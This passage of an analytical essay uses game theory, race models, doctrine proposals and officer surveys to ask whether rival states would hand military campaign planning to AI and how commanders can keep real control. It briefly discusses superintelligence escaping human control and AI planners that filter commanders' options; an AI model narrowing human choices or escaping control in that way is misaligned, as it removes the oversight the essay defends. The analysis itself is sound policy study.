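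This is the game of *chicken*, named after a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Each side wants to be the only one that defers, and the worst result comes when both do. The advantage goes to whoever commits first. If a government publicly disbanded its planning staff, its rival would get 35 by holding back and 32 by deferring too, so it would hold back. Destroying the ability to return to human planning would therefore be a bargaining advantage, unless both governments did it before either heard of the other's decision.

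If the extra 8 is removed and a state that defers alone instead loses 8, perhaps because its allies stop sharing intelligence with it, the lone deferrer gets 47 instead of 55. Each state now does best by matching its rival's choice, whether that is to hold back or to defer. This is an *assurance game*, often called a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together, although either can catch a rabbit alone. Mutual restraint and mutual deference are both *Nash equilibria*, outcomes in which neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. Both sides prefer mutual restraint, but each needs assurance that the other will hold back.

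| Game | Both hold back | Lone deferrer | Its rival | Both defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (*k* = 5) | 50 | 55 | 35 | 40 |
| Chicken (extra 8 if both defer) | 50 | 55 | 35 | 32 |
| Assurance game (penalty of 8 for deferring alone) | 50 | 47 | 35 | 40 |
| Restraint is dominant (*k* = 12) | 50 | 48 | 28 | 26 |

In all four games, deferring improves a state's chance of winning by an amount worth 10. What differs is the cost that the state brings on itself by deferring, and whether that cost depends on the rival's choice:

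| | Cost below 10 if the rival defers | Cost above 10 if the rival defers |
|---|---|---|
| **Cost below 10 if the rival holds back** | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
| **Cost above 10 if the rival holds back** | Assurance game | Restraint is dominant |

*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, uses the prisoner's dilemma to represent capability races, chicken to represent brinkmanship and the stag hunt to represent the adoption of safe practices. In one prisoner's dilemma, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or develop them faster. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended faster development, while Claude Opus 4.5 recommended the limit. These are single answers to a single scenario, but if a government asked an AI model whether to defer to AI, the advice might likewise depend on the model.

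### What a state believes about its rival

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state's beliefs about its rival don't affect its choice, because deferring gains it 5 whether or not the rival defers. Those beliefs are also irrelevant when *k* is 12. If the United States and China were in either situation, evidence that one was about to defer would give the other no new reason to defer.

In the other two games, a state's choice depends on whether it thinks its rival has deferred, but that belief has opposite effects in the two games. Let *p* be the probability that a state assigns to its rival having deferred. In chicken, deferring gains 5 if the rival holds back and loses 3 if it doesn't, so the state defers when 5(1 − *p*) is greater than 3*p*, or when *p* is below 62.5 percent. A government that suspects its rival has deferred therefore has more reason to hold back.

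In the assurance game, deferring gains 5 if the rival has deferred and loses 3 if it hasn't. If *p* is the probability that the rival has deferred, the state defers when 5*p* is greater than 3(1 − *p*), which is when *p* is above 37.5 percent. A government that knew nothing about its rival and put the odds at even would therefore defer. Its rival might reason the same way, and both would end up with 40, although both preferred restraint and neither was hostile. A larger penalty for deferring alone raises the threshold, to 50 percent with a penalty of 10 and 75 percent with a penalty of 20.

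Careless claims about rivals are therefore most dangerous in an assurance game. If a speech convinced a government that the chance of its rival deferring to AI was 40 percent rather than 30, the government would defer, and its rival, on learning this, would be right to defer too. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes the AI arms race narrative as self-fulfilling in this way, because competitive rhetoric justifies behaviour that makes everyone less secure. The American missile build-up after Sputnik similarly began with an overestimate of Soviet missiles, and it continued after satellite photographs corrected the error.

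People may follow a rival's lead even when the payoffs give them little reason to. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 people played a race in pairs. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step, while an unsafe one moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. But players who won or tied risked a setback, which was more likely the more often they had chosen unsafely, up to a maximum chance of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. Races lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

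The researchers had expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was higher, but found no significant difference between the 60 and 90 percent groups. Players' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either. Players were more likely to make an unsafe choice when their rival had just made one. Those who had fallen behind also took more risks, though this result was statistically significant in only some of the analyses. The researchers looked for these patterns after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment should test them. The setback hurt only the player who had taken the risks, whereas a military disaster might hurt both sides.

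Doubts about whether a rival is rational can be worse than doubts about its plans. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that develop a dangerous technology until each decides to stop for good. Each suspects that the other may be a "crazy type" that will never stop. If trust is low, they race until disaster strikes. If it is intermediate, they may stop at once or race to disaster, and if it is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Learning sooner that a rival has stopped doesn't always help, because each firm is then tempted to wait for the other to go first. The model assumes that stopping is permanent, which fits military planning poorly. A government that put its officers back in charge could defer to AI again a month later, so its rival would have less reason to trust the change.

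### Models of technology races

Economists and political scientists have studied similar choices for over a decade, usually in races to be first to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Competitors in these races give up safety for speed, much as a military might give up reviewing its plans.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score wins, and then causes a disaster with a probability of 1 minus its safety. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is *enmity*. Everyone gets 0 in a disaster, so a team with an enmity of 1 regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

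Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity make the race more dangerous. More surprisingly, so does more information, because a team that learns a rival is just behind it knows that even a slight cut in safety could decide the race. The bottom row shows an exception. When teams are less hostile and capability matters little compared with taking risks, the race is safer if every team knows everything than if each knows only its own position.

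This comes partly from the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. They call a race *decisive* if a small lead in performance greatly improves the chance of winning, and find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. In their model, openness leads states to compete less if they discover they are far apart, but to cut safety drastically if they discover they are close. Openness is therefore safer than secrecy unless the race is highly decisive. In one case they plot, secrecy becomes safer once a state in an even race could raise its chance of winning to about 65 percent by giving up a tenth of full safety.

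Rivals would probably be safer knowing how good each other's planners were if better planning seldom decides wars between peers. If it often does, the same knowledge could push two well-matched states to cut their reviews. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their theory with a few chosen historical cases, but don't test it. The public success of Sputnik, when the United States was close behind, set off a space race, while South Africa's secret nuclear weapons did not prompt its rivals to build their own.

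They also find that a race becomes more dangerous if the loser can cause a disaster too, because each competitor then controls less of the total risk and has less reason to be careful. This is a bigger problem in a race to defer to AI than in a race to invent it, because in a war both sides' AI planners would be running at once.

The closest published match to the contest for 100 is a RAND model from *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), in which two countries choose between normal and accelerated development. The winner gets *A* and the loser gets *B*. A country that develops normally against an accelerating rival wins with probability *x*. If either country accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by *c*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*. If *A* is 100, *B* is 0 and *x* is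 0.4, the threshold for *c* is 10, the same as before.

Above the threshold, the two models give different results. In the contest for 100, restraint becomes the dominant strategy. In the RAND model, the countries face an assurance game, and mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium however bad the disaster would be. Abraham and colleagues count *c* only once, so a country whose rival has already accelerated adds no danger by joining in. When *c* is 12, a country accelerates if it thinks there is more than a one in six chance that its rival has. A country that puts the odds at even has no reason to accelerate once *c* reaches 20.

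Counting the risk of disaster only once makes sense for an invention that one country will make first, but less sense for deference to AI. If two militaries each defer to an AI planner, either planner could start an accidental war. The second planner would add little danger only if the first had already made disaster very likely.

Much of the dispute over whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma is about how much racing would harm all sides. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, in which cooperation is the better strategy because racing would make great-power war and loss of control more likely. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay by a philosophy teacher, calculates that if losing control of the AI would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, the race becomes a stag hunt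 once the chance of losing control passes 10 percent. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) still calls the race a prisoner's dilemma, on the assumption that states value relative capability above safety because defeat is an immediate danger and misaligned AI a later one.

These arguments carry over only partly to deference. A superintelligence that escaped human control might kill everyone, and almost no gain would justify a large chance of that. A campaign planner that governments could still switch off might cause an accidental war, which would be terrible but limited, so its *k* could well fall below the threshold. Someone could therefore believe that building superintelligence is an assurance game and that deferring to a military planner is a prisoner's dilemma.

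A newer model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, lets competitors change speed at any time. Two firms advance while safety research improves at a steady rate, and the risk of disaster grows as the more advanced firm gets further ahead of what is safe. When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium but lasting mutual restraint is not. At intermediate risk, both are equilibria, and at high risk racing no longer is. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a time, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh designed the model for companies but think it may also apply to the United States and China. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that adding risks that accumulate over time could create conditions for cooperation.

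### Repeated choices

A single choice is a poor description of peacetime rivalry, in which governments review their staffs, budgets and exercises every year. If the two states play the prisoner's dilemma again and again, each can hold back for as long as the other does and defer permanently once the other defers. Game theorists call this policy a *grim trigger*. A state that cheats gets 55 once and 40 in every later round, instead of 50 every time. If *d* is the chance of another round, honesty pays when

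50/(1 − *d*) ≥ 55 + 40*d*/(1 − *d*),

which means when *d* is at least one third.

That condition assumes that the rival notices the cheating at once. If noticing takes an extra round, the cheater gets 55 twice, and *d* must be at least 58 percent. Deference is hard to see from outside, so noticing could take much longer, and inspections would be needed to detect it sooner.

The threat also weakens if one round might settle everything. Abraham and colleagues point out that cooperation breaks down when both sides know which round will be the last. Neither loses anything by cheating in that round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the one before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A government that expected a war over the island next spring would care little about its rival's behaviour in later years.

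### Unequal states

Suppose the neighbour is three times as strong as the island republic, *a* is still 1.5 and *k* is 7.5. At first neither defers, and the republic has a 25 percent chance of winning. It gains slightly by deferring, which raises its chance to 33 percent. The neighbour then gains by deferring too, which restores the original odds. But now the republic does better to stop deferring, because the danger its planner adds outweighs the benefit when the neighbour has a planner too. Once the republic stops, the neighbour has no reason to continue, so both return to their original choices and no pair of choices is stable.

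Real governments could hardly change course so often, but the example shows why the weaker side may move first. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models races for risky technologies and finds that a state that is far behind, or only moderately hostile to the leader, doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. A bitter rival that is closer behind cuts corners because it thinks it could win, but only by taking a risk, so the shared danger falls if it catches up.

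*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result for superintelligence. When two states are nearly equal and don't greatly fear disaster, both race. When one is well ahead, it may pause while the other races in the hope of overtaking it, which the paper calls "subversion". If both fear disaster enough, both pause. The paper sets the chance of catastrophe from racing at 15 percent, based on surveys of AI researchers.

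A state that expects to lose may also care less about disaster. In the contest for 100, both sides have the same *k*, but a government facing conquest has less left to lose. The republic's cabinet might accept a risk of uncontrolled war that its neighbour would find absurd.

### Leaders who misjudge the danger

Governments act on their estimates of *k*. Suppose *k* is really 12, so both states should hold back, but both governments estimate it at 8. Both defer, and each gets 26 instead of 50. If only one makes the mistake, it defers alone and gets 48, while its better-informed rival gets 28. The mistaken government loses 2 and its rival loses 22, so a state has good reason to share evidence of the danger with its rival.

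Roussel and colleagues cite open letters and opinion polls to argue that people increasingly see uncontrolled AI as dangerous. Their evidence concerns superintelligence and comes largely from researchers and the public. Defence ministries may see AI campaign planners quite differently, especially if they hear mostly from officers who want the software and companies that sell it. They may also misjudge *a*. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that two sides could go to war each believing that its chances are good. Similarly, two governments that each overrate their own planner would both overestimate the gain from deferring to it.

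Even when the estimate is correct, better technology can lead to a worse result. If engineers reduce *k* from 12 to 9, each planner becomes safer, but the danger falls below the threshold, so both states defer and each gets 32 instead of 50. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe call this effect *risk compensation*. Safety research can still be useful, since reducing *k* to 1 would leave each state with 48. But modest improvements could do harm if they left most of the risk in place and still persuaded governments to stop reviewing plans.

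The contest for 100 also leaves out any benefit of deferring other than a better chance of winning. A good planner might spare a state's own soldiers or end a war sooner. If these benefits were worth 12 to each state that deferred, mutual deference would give each 52, which is better than mutual restraint. The contest would then be what game theorists call *deadlock*, not a race to the bottom, though each state would still rather be the only one to defer.

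## Doctrine that keeps commanders deciding

In the contest for 100, a state that refuses to defer gives up some of its strength. How much it gives up depends partly on *doctrine*, a military's authoritative teaching on how to fight. Doctrine covers who may make which decisions, how a staff prepares them and what officers practise in peacetime. If doctrine lets a general use AI for most of her planning and still change the plan without losing much time, she has less reason to defer to the AI, even when her rival does.

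### Reserved decisions

The simplest rule is a list of decisions that only a named person may make. On the island, the cabinet might decide the aim of the campaign and whether to attack the mainland, and the general might decide whether to move her last uncommitted brigades. Software could handle convoy routes and repair schedules without anyone's approval.

In *The Triage Trap*, Eli Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, would protect human judgment where the consequences are irreversible and let other steps run at machine speed. He is writing mainly about targets, but the same test can be used to choose which campaign decisions go on the list. Deciding which coast to send the last reserve to belongs there, because brigades sent to the wrong one could not get back in time.

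A short list does little harm, since most of these decisions can wait hours or days, but a long one would make the general a bottleneck, and she would soon be signing things without reading them. The list also has to name deputies, or the neighbour could paralyse the army by cutting the general's telephone line.

### The triage trap

A general can have sole authority over the reserve and still have no real choice about where to send it. Suppose the system assigns a low probability to a southern landing and presents three plans, all of which send the reserve north. Talbert calls this the *triage trap*, in which the software determines which options reach the commander and she approves one of them. It differs from automation bias, in which she would see a southern plan but give it too little weight. Training her to be sceptical might correct automation bias, but it can't help her weigh a plan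 she never sees.

According to Talbert, existing doctrine on command sets out who may decide and how to delegate, but assumes that commanders can see their options. He wants doctrine to specify when software must show competing explanations, alternative targets or its own uncertainty, even if that takes longer.

Talbert's own example comes from a training exercise in which an AI system monitored a hotel's cameras. A man left by a side exit with his head lowered and wearing a simple disguise, and the system gave that camera's footage low priority. An analyst later rewound the footage and recognised him by his uneven walk. Talbert offers this only as an illustration. The analyst could correct the system only because the footage was still available, so a planning staff would likewise need the original reports as well as the system's summary.

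Showing more options takes more time to read, and a system could satisfy the rule by adding two plans that nobody would choose. Displaying uncertainty doesn't help when the system is confident and wrong. KataGo estimated a high chance of winning in games it was about to lose, so an accurate display of its confidence would have reassured its user. A stronger rule would require each plan to rest on a different explanation of what the enemy is doing, and would have officers write at least one of the plans from evidence the system had not filtered.

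Talbert also proposes several smaller measures:

- The software hides its confidence score until the officer has recorded a first judgment, because the number would influence it.
- Questioning a recommendation takes no more effort than accepting it. If approval takes one click and a challenge takes five, most people will approve.
- Where there are enough people, one person finds a target and another authorises the strike.
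- Whoever authorises it first writes one sentence explaining why.

An officer can write the sentence in seconds, but a tired one could copy it from the screen. Separating the two jobs takes more people and some time, and Talbert accepts that small units may not be able to do it.

### Staffs that can work without the system

A general can reject the AI's plan more easily if her staff can write another. The smaller headquarters that Richards and Arrington want to test could scatter more easily and would give off fewer signals for an enemy to detect. But a staff also needs spare people in case it loses a network link or a section chief during a crisis.

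Doctrine could therefore require at least enough officers to produce a workable plan with the system switched off. The larger staff would be a bigger target, and the military would have to pay officers who may look idle on most days. The US Army's targeting cell did with about 20 people what had once taken more than 2,000, which suggests how much work would fall on a small staff if its software failed. That failure would probably come on the day of the landing, when the neighbour would try to jam the system.

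Officers keep their planning skills by using them, so some exercises would have to run without AI. These exercises would take time from learning to work with the software, and in the United States they would also face the budget review that Hegseth's January memo orders. But they would show the general how good her staff's own plans are, which she needs to know when deciding whether to replace an AI plan she rejects with one of theirs. Switching the system off without warning halfway through an exercise would also test whether the staff understood the AI's plan well enough to carry on.

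### Limits inside the software

Elise Annett of the US National Defense University thinks that rules work better inside a system than in occasional reviews by outsiders. In *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power* (2026), she proposes building legal and policy limits into a model's objectives, its screens and the thresholds at which it must involve a person. For example, the republic's planner might draft an order to move the last reserve but be unable to send it without the general's code, so nobody would have to remember the rule.

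In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler agrees that commanders should exercise control early, through testing, legal review and limits on what a system may do, because people can't reliably interrupt fast operations at the last second. He also warns that requiring a human in the loop is meaningless if the person only gives procedural approval. The code has this weakness, since it proves that the general was there but not that she thought about the order.

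Fixed limits can also be wrong. If the software always keeps two brigades around the capital, it will keep them there even when they are needed at the southern port. Germany's railway schedule in 1914 shows the danger of settling too much in advance. The general therefore needs a way to override a limit, but she will be tempted to use it too often.

Annett would let the human role change with the tempo of the fighting and the risk of escalation. People would approve some of the machine's actions, supervise others and, in a looser role, shape the aims and thresholds within which it works. That makes sense for shooting down missiles, but for campaign decisions the enemy could exploit it by using feints to speed up the fighting until authority passed to an AI planner it had already learned to fool.

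### One decision in two headquarters

Suppose the neighbour has landed in the north and the republic's last two brigades wait behind that front. At 02:00 satellites detect twenty more transports heading for the south coast, due to arrive at about 07:24. The brigades need two hours to fuel and load and three hours to drive south.

| Time | Headquarters without the rules | Headquarters with the rules |
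|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | The system recommends sending both brigades south, with 91 percent confidence | The system offers two explanations, a second landing or a feint to draw the reserve away |
| 02:01 | The duty officer approves | The duty officer orders the brigades to load and wakes the general, who alone may move them |
| 02:30 | The staff turns to other work | Two officers ask what the neighbour would want the system to do, and send a drone to look at the ships |
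| 03:45 | The brigades are still loading | The drone shows ships riding high in the water, as empty ones do |
| 04:01 | Both brigades finish loading and drive south | Both brigades finish loading, and the general keeps them in the north |

If the ships are empty, the headquarters without the rules has exposed the northern front needlessly. If the drone had found them heavily loaded, the brigades would have left at 04:01 under either headquarters. The review requires a drone and some lost sleep, but it doesn't delay the brigades because it happens while they load.

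If the brigades were already loaded and had a five-hour drive ahead, the general would have only 24 minutes, too little for the drone to reach the ships and report. She would need to have decided earlier on what evidence she would send the reserve south. And if cloud hid the ships and she wrongly guessed that they were a feint, she would lose a port that the duty officer who approved in one minute would have saved. The rules improve her chances only if, before the brigades have to leave, her staff can find something the system missed or misread.

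### What the official rules cover

No published American rule requires a headquarters to work this way. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it, unless an exemption applies, such as the one for supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks. The officials check, among other things, that testing covers realistic enemy countermeasures. But the directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so software whose errors could send two brigades to the wrong coast needs no such approval.

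Even for weapons, Just Security notes that the key phrase has no formal definition, and that the United States told the United Nations in 2016 that the right level of judgment varies with the circumstances. It is also unclear whether the directive covers AI agents that propose courses of action as part of a chain leading to a strike.

In June 2026, the White House ordered an update to the directive within 90 days. That deadline passed on 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. The update is supposed to ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command, which the order defines as a succession of individuals. The order also calls for a separate policy on AI in national security systems generally, which could cover planning software. A week after the order, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask how he would limit the risks if the update sped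 up fielding, shortened testing or curtailed commanders' judgment over the use of force.

Congress has also begun to act. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). The research institute LawAI reports that the 2026 defence act requires a steering committee of senior Pentagon officials to write policy on evaluating and governing advanced AI. That committee could write a rule for campaign planners, though its remit is much wider.

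British and NATO texts are broader but less specific about what anyone must do. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional website, quotes a British policy of November 2024 that calls for "appropriate human oversight", and NATO principles that call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. These principles concern AI in defence generally, so they can apply to planning, but a general who approved plans without reading them might still claim to meet them.

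China does not appear to have published a rule for campaign planning either. Filler cites a Chinese paper, submitted to the international talks on conventional weapons, which affirms that humans must remain responsible for military uses of AI. That diplomatic position includes no guidance for a Chinese staff on how to examine a plan.

### Whether the rules would survive a war

Written rules already restrain some weapons. According to Just Security, Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but in the field an operator has made the final decision to attack. Such restraint is fragile, because a military that relies on procedure to limit a capable machine can quickly change the procedure.

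Under the US directive, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". A waiver leaves the basic requirement for human judgment in place but removes the review in which officials check that a weapon meets it. AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation, summarises a provision under which the Pentagon would have to tell Congress about any waiver within 30 days, with its reasons and expected duration. The strikes on Iran lasted 38 days, so Congress might learn of a waiver when a campaign of similar length was almost over.

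Militaries also drift from their rules without waiving them. Talbert expects informal workarounds under pressure, and fears that officers will come to carry out safeguards mechanically, without exercising any judgment. Even in peacetime, the Pentagon's AI weapons and projects do not always closely follow the department's own guidelines, according to officials cited in a congressional watchdog's October report, which Eisner (2026) describes in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. Senior leaders may also want looser rules. Hegseth's memo implied that the department would reassess earlier restraints, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The board he set up to remove barriers can waive any requirement not written into law, so supporters of a rule have good reason to seek a statute.

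A government facing defeat would repeal or ignore a rule that loses battles, even one set by statute. The rules most likely to last are those that help the side that keeps them. A staff that can plan without its software can keep fighting through jamming. Officers who look for a second explanation make the army harder to deceive, and exercises without the software maintain both abilities. In the contest for 100, dropping these rules could push *a* below 1, in which case the republic should keep them whatever its neighbour does.

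Other rules mainly protect both sides. If the cabinet must approve every strike on the mainland, accidental escalation becomes less likely, which benefits both the republic and its neighbour. But the republic alone might miss its one chance to sink the fleet in port, so it would be under more pressure to drop this rule if the neighbour had no equivalent.

A military may drop useful rules before a war shows their value. Spare officers cost money every month and a second explanation takes time in every exercise, while the disaster they prevent may come once in a generation. Talbert complains that militaries favor speed when every measure rewards momentum and none rewards deliberation. Annett recommends measuring the quality of decisions, including how well a commander can control escalation. A military could also have two headquarters fight the same exercise, one with the rules and one without,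 against opponents free to jam the network and study the planner beforehand. The Nellis trial compared people against software but did not test the rules. The pilot headquarters that Richards and Arrington propose would be a good place to do so.

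## Military professional identity as a brake

Rules that require commanders to make the decisions will last longer if officers want to make them. Many probably do, because they spend decades learning to plan and command, and that work earns them rank and respect. Officers have resisted new machines before, sometimes for good reasons, but in the best-known cases they only delayed the change. An AI strategist could also take over much of a general's judgment while she keeps her rank and still signs the orders.

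### What officers regard as their work

The political scientist Samuel Huntington gave the classic account of the officer's profession in *The Soldier and the State* (1957). He argued that officers form a profession, like doctors or lawyers, because they have specialised expertise, a responsibility to society and a sense of forming a distinct body. He called their expertise "the management of violence", a phrase borrowed from Harold Lasswell, by which he meant directing an armed force, not fighting in it or running its equipment. Engineers and doctors in uniform do essential work, but Huntington thought they supported the profession as pharmacists support physicians. He also judged officers by the size and complexity of the force they could direct. Someone who could lead only a squad was barely a professional, while someone who could direct a large campaign on land, at sea and in the air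 was at the top of the vocation.

In *The Professional Soldier* (1960), the sociologist Morris Janowitz described American officers as a mixture of heroic leaders, managers and technical specialists. He argued that new technology had made the managers more important, and that their skills increasingly resembled those of civilian executives. If Janowitz was right, officers have already changed how they see themselves to suit new technology, and they could do so again for AI.

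Andrew Abbott, another sociologist, explained why professions defend some tasks and give up others. In *The System of Professions* (1988), he argued that they compete for *jurisdiction*, his term for control over kinds of work. A professional diagnoses a problem, infers what to do and then treats it. The inference matters most when the diagnosis doesn't settle the treatment. Once a task becomes routine, a profession may pass it to subordinates or lose it to a rival group or a machine.

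Gunnery and logistics contain many routine tasks. Naval officers let mechanical computers work out where to aim a ship's guns because the calculations followed known rules, but they still decided whether to fire. Software that schedules the island republic's supply convoys does similar work. But even if the general knows exactly where the enemy fleet is, he still has to judge whether to give up the southern port to save the capital. That choice is inference in Abbott's sense and near the top of Huntington's scale, so officers have more reason to keep control of it than they had to keep control of the gunnery calculations.

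### Cavalry, missiles and drones

After the First World War, many American cavalry officers accepted armoured vehicles only as an addition to the horse. Major General John Herr, who became chief of cavalry in 1938, opposed mechanising horse regiments. The German victory in France settled the argument. In July 1940 the army moved its mechanised cavalry into a new Armored Force, and in March 1942 it abolished Herr's post. The resistance had lasted about twenty years. Some cavalrymen had opposed it, including Adna Chaffee, who became the first head of the Armored Force.

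Herr's side had some sound arguments. Early tanks broke down often and couldn't cross some ground that horses could, and the Soviet army used cavalry throughout the Second World War. Armies also still needed the cavalry's scouting skills. But scouts could work from vehicles, so by the late 1930s those who insisted on keeping horses were mostly defending a way of life.

American air force leaders, many of whom had made their careers in bombers, were slow to back the intercontinental ballistic missile. They cancelled an early project in 1947, revived it in 1951 with little money, and preferred to fund winged missiles that flew like aircraft. Trevor Gardner, a civilian official, then asked a committee of scientists under the mathematician John von Neumann to review the work. In 1954 the committee recommended a much faster programme, and the air force gave the job to a new organisation under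 General Bernard Schriever. President Eisenhower made the missile a top national priority the next year.

In *Developing the ICBM* (1976), the political scientist Edmund Beard blames much of the delay in building an American ICBM on the air force's organisation and beliefs. Some of the air force's doubts about missiles were sound, though. Until the early 1950s, nuclear warheads powerful enough to make up for a missile's poor accuracy were too heavy for a practical missile to carry. Bombers also had a lasting advantage, because a government can recall a bomber after takeoff but not a ballistic missile after launch. The generals who defended bombers were therefore preserving time to reverse a decision to attack, as well as protecting their own status.

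Pilots were slow to accept drones. In a 2008 speech, Robert Gates, the secretary of defense, recalled that in 1992, when he ran the CIA, the air force had refused to share the cost of a pilotless aircraft. He complained that getting more surveillance aircraft to Iraq and Afghanistan was still "like pulling teeth". Two months later he removed the air force's top civilian and its top general, officially over the mishandling of nuclear weapons. The new chief, Norton Schwartz, had flown transport planes rather than fighters or bombers. The two wars created demand for drones, and the air force was soon training more drone pilots than fighter and bomber pilots combined.

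Pilots had reason to be cautious, because slow drones are easy to shoot down. Some troops on the ground agreed. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) cites 2017 research finding that soldiers under fire trusted crewed aircraft more than drones, though drone operators disputed the finding. Status mattered too. In 2013 the Pentagon announced a medal, ranked above the Bronze Star, for drone crews and others, but withdrew it two months later after veterans protested.

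Officers in these cases delayed change by seven to twenty years, until a lost battle, a war or determined civilians overcame their resistance. The cases are famous partly because the new technology was eventually adopted, so they may make resistance look weaker than it usually is. The changes also threatened officers less than an AI strategist would. Cavalrymen went on to command tanks, bomber generals acquired missiles, and the air force reserved its drones for trained pilots while the army let enlisted soldiers fly them. An officer who gave up strategic judgment to an AI would have no equivalent work to move to.

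However, she might not notice the loss. Everyone can see when a cavalryman's horse is taken away, but a general who routinely approves an AI's plans keeps her headquarters and her title. Abbott noted that professions often keep formal control of work that others largely do. If the general's pride depends on her position, she may fight an order that puts a machine above her but accept a machine that only advises her, even if she always agrees with it.

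Even a delay could affect a race. In the contest for 100, suppose each state's deference adds a danger of 5 to both states, and angry officers would inflict a further loss of 6 on their own government by resigning or working slowly. A state that deferred would then gain 10 but lose 11, so both governments would hold back. But if only the republic's officers resisted, its neighbour would defer and the republic would get 35 instead of 50. Its government would then want obedient officers even more, though until it found them, deferring would still leave it slightly worse off than holding back.

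### What officers and cadets tell researchers

Paul Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, has come closest to testing whether officers resist AI more as its decisions become more strategic. *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) reports an experiment with officers at the army's and navy's war colleges, who are among the most likely to become generals and admirals. Lushenko randomly assigned them descriptions of AI that made tactical or strategic decisions under human or machine oversight. A comparison group read a description that specified neither the level of decision nor the type of oversight. The officers rated their trust in the technology and their support for it from one to five.

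Officers' trust in strategic AI under machine oversight was 18.8 percent lower than in the comparison group, and their support was 18.3 percent lower. Their trust in strategic AI under human oversight was only 10.5 percent lower. They gave the most support to tactical AI under machine oversight, although they trusted it less than they supported it. Lushenko suggests that officers may feel obliged to accept ways of fighting that go against their preferences.

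The officers objected most to the arrangement closest to strategic deference. But human oversight removed much of their distrust, so their hostility didn't simply increase as decisions became more strategic. The survey had no question about how much the overseer would have to do, so an officer who disliked the idea of an AI general might have been content with an AI adviser whose plans she approved without reading.

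A second experiment at the same colleges tested what makes officers trust a system. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) asked each officer to rate nine imaginary systems that differed in nine respects, including accuracy, purpose and the number of civilians they killed. Nearly 100 officers gave usable answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as neutral, average trust was 0.68 when people shared control with the machine and 0.59 when it was fully autonomous. Civilian deaths mattered far more, as trust was 0.31 lower at the highest number of deaths than at the lowest.

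Lushenko presents these results as evidence about strategic decisions, but the officers read about "a new AI-enabled military technology" that army forces used in a large war. Many of them probably pictured a weapon or a sensor rather than a campaign planner. The averages also don't show that officers refused the technology, since even the fully autonomous systems scored above neutral.

The two experiments also provide evidence on whether fear of rivals overcomes officers' doubts. In the first, officers who believed that other countries' adoption of AI compelled the United States to follow tended to trust AI more. In the second, telling officers that China or Russia had adopted a system made no difference to their trust. The second result is better evidence of cause and effect, because Lushenko assigned the information at random. One officer saw a reason to be less trusting, because if China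 had the technology, it might have developed counters to it.

Officers in Finland, which has a long border with Russia, seem more worried about falling behind. Turunen and Keinonen, in *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 134 students on the country's general staff officer course in 2023 and 2025. Most had served ten to fifteen years. Asked whether militaries should limit AI to routine data collection and monitoring, most of those who answered in autumn 2025 wanted to use it as widely as possible, arguing that limits would only give the adversary the advantage. This was a significant change from earlier answers, though different officers took the course each time.

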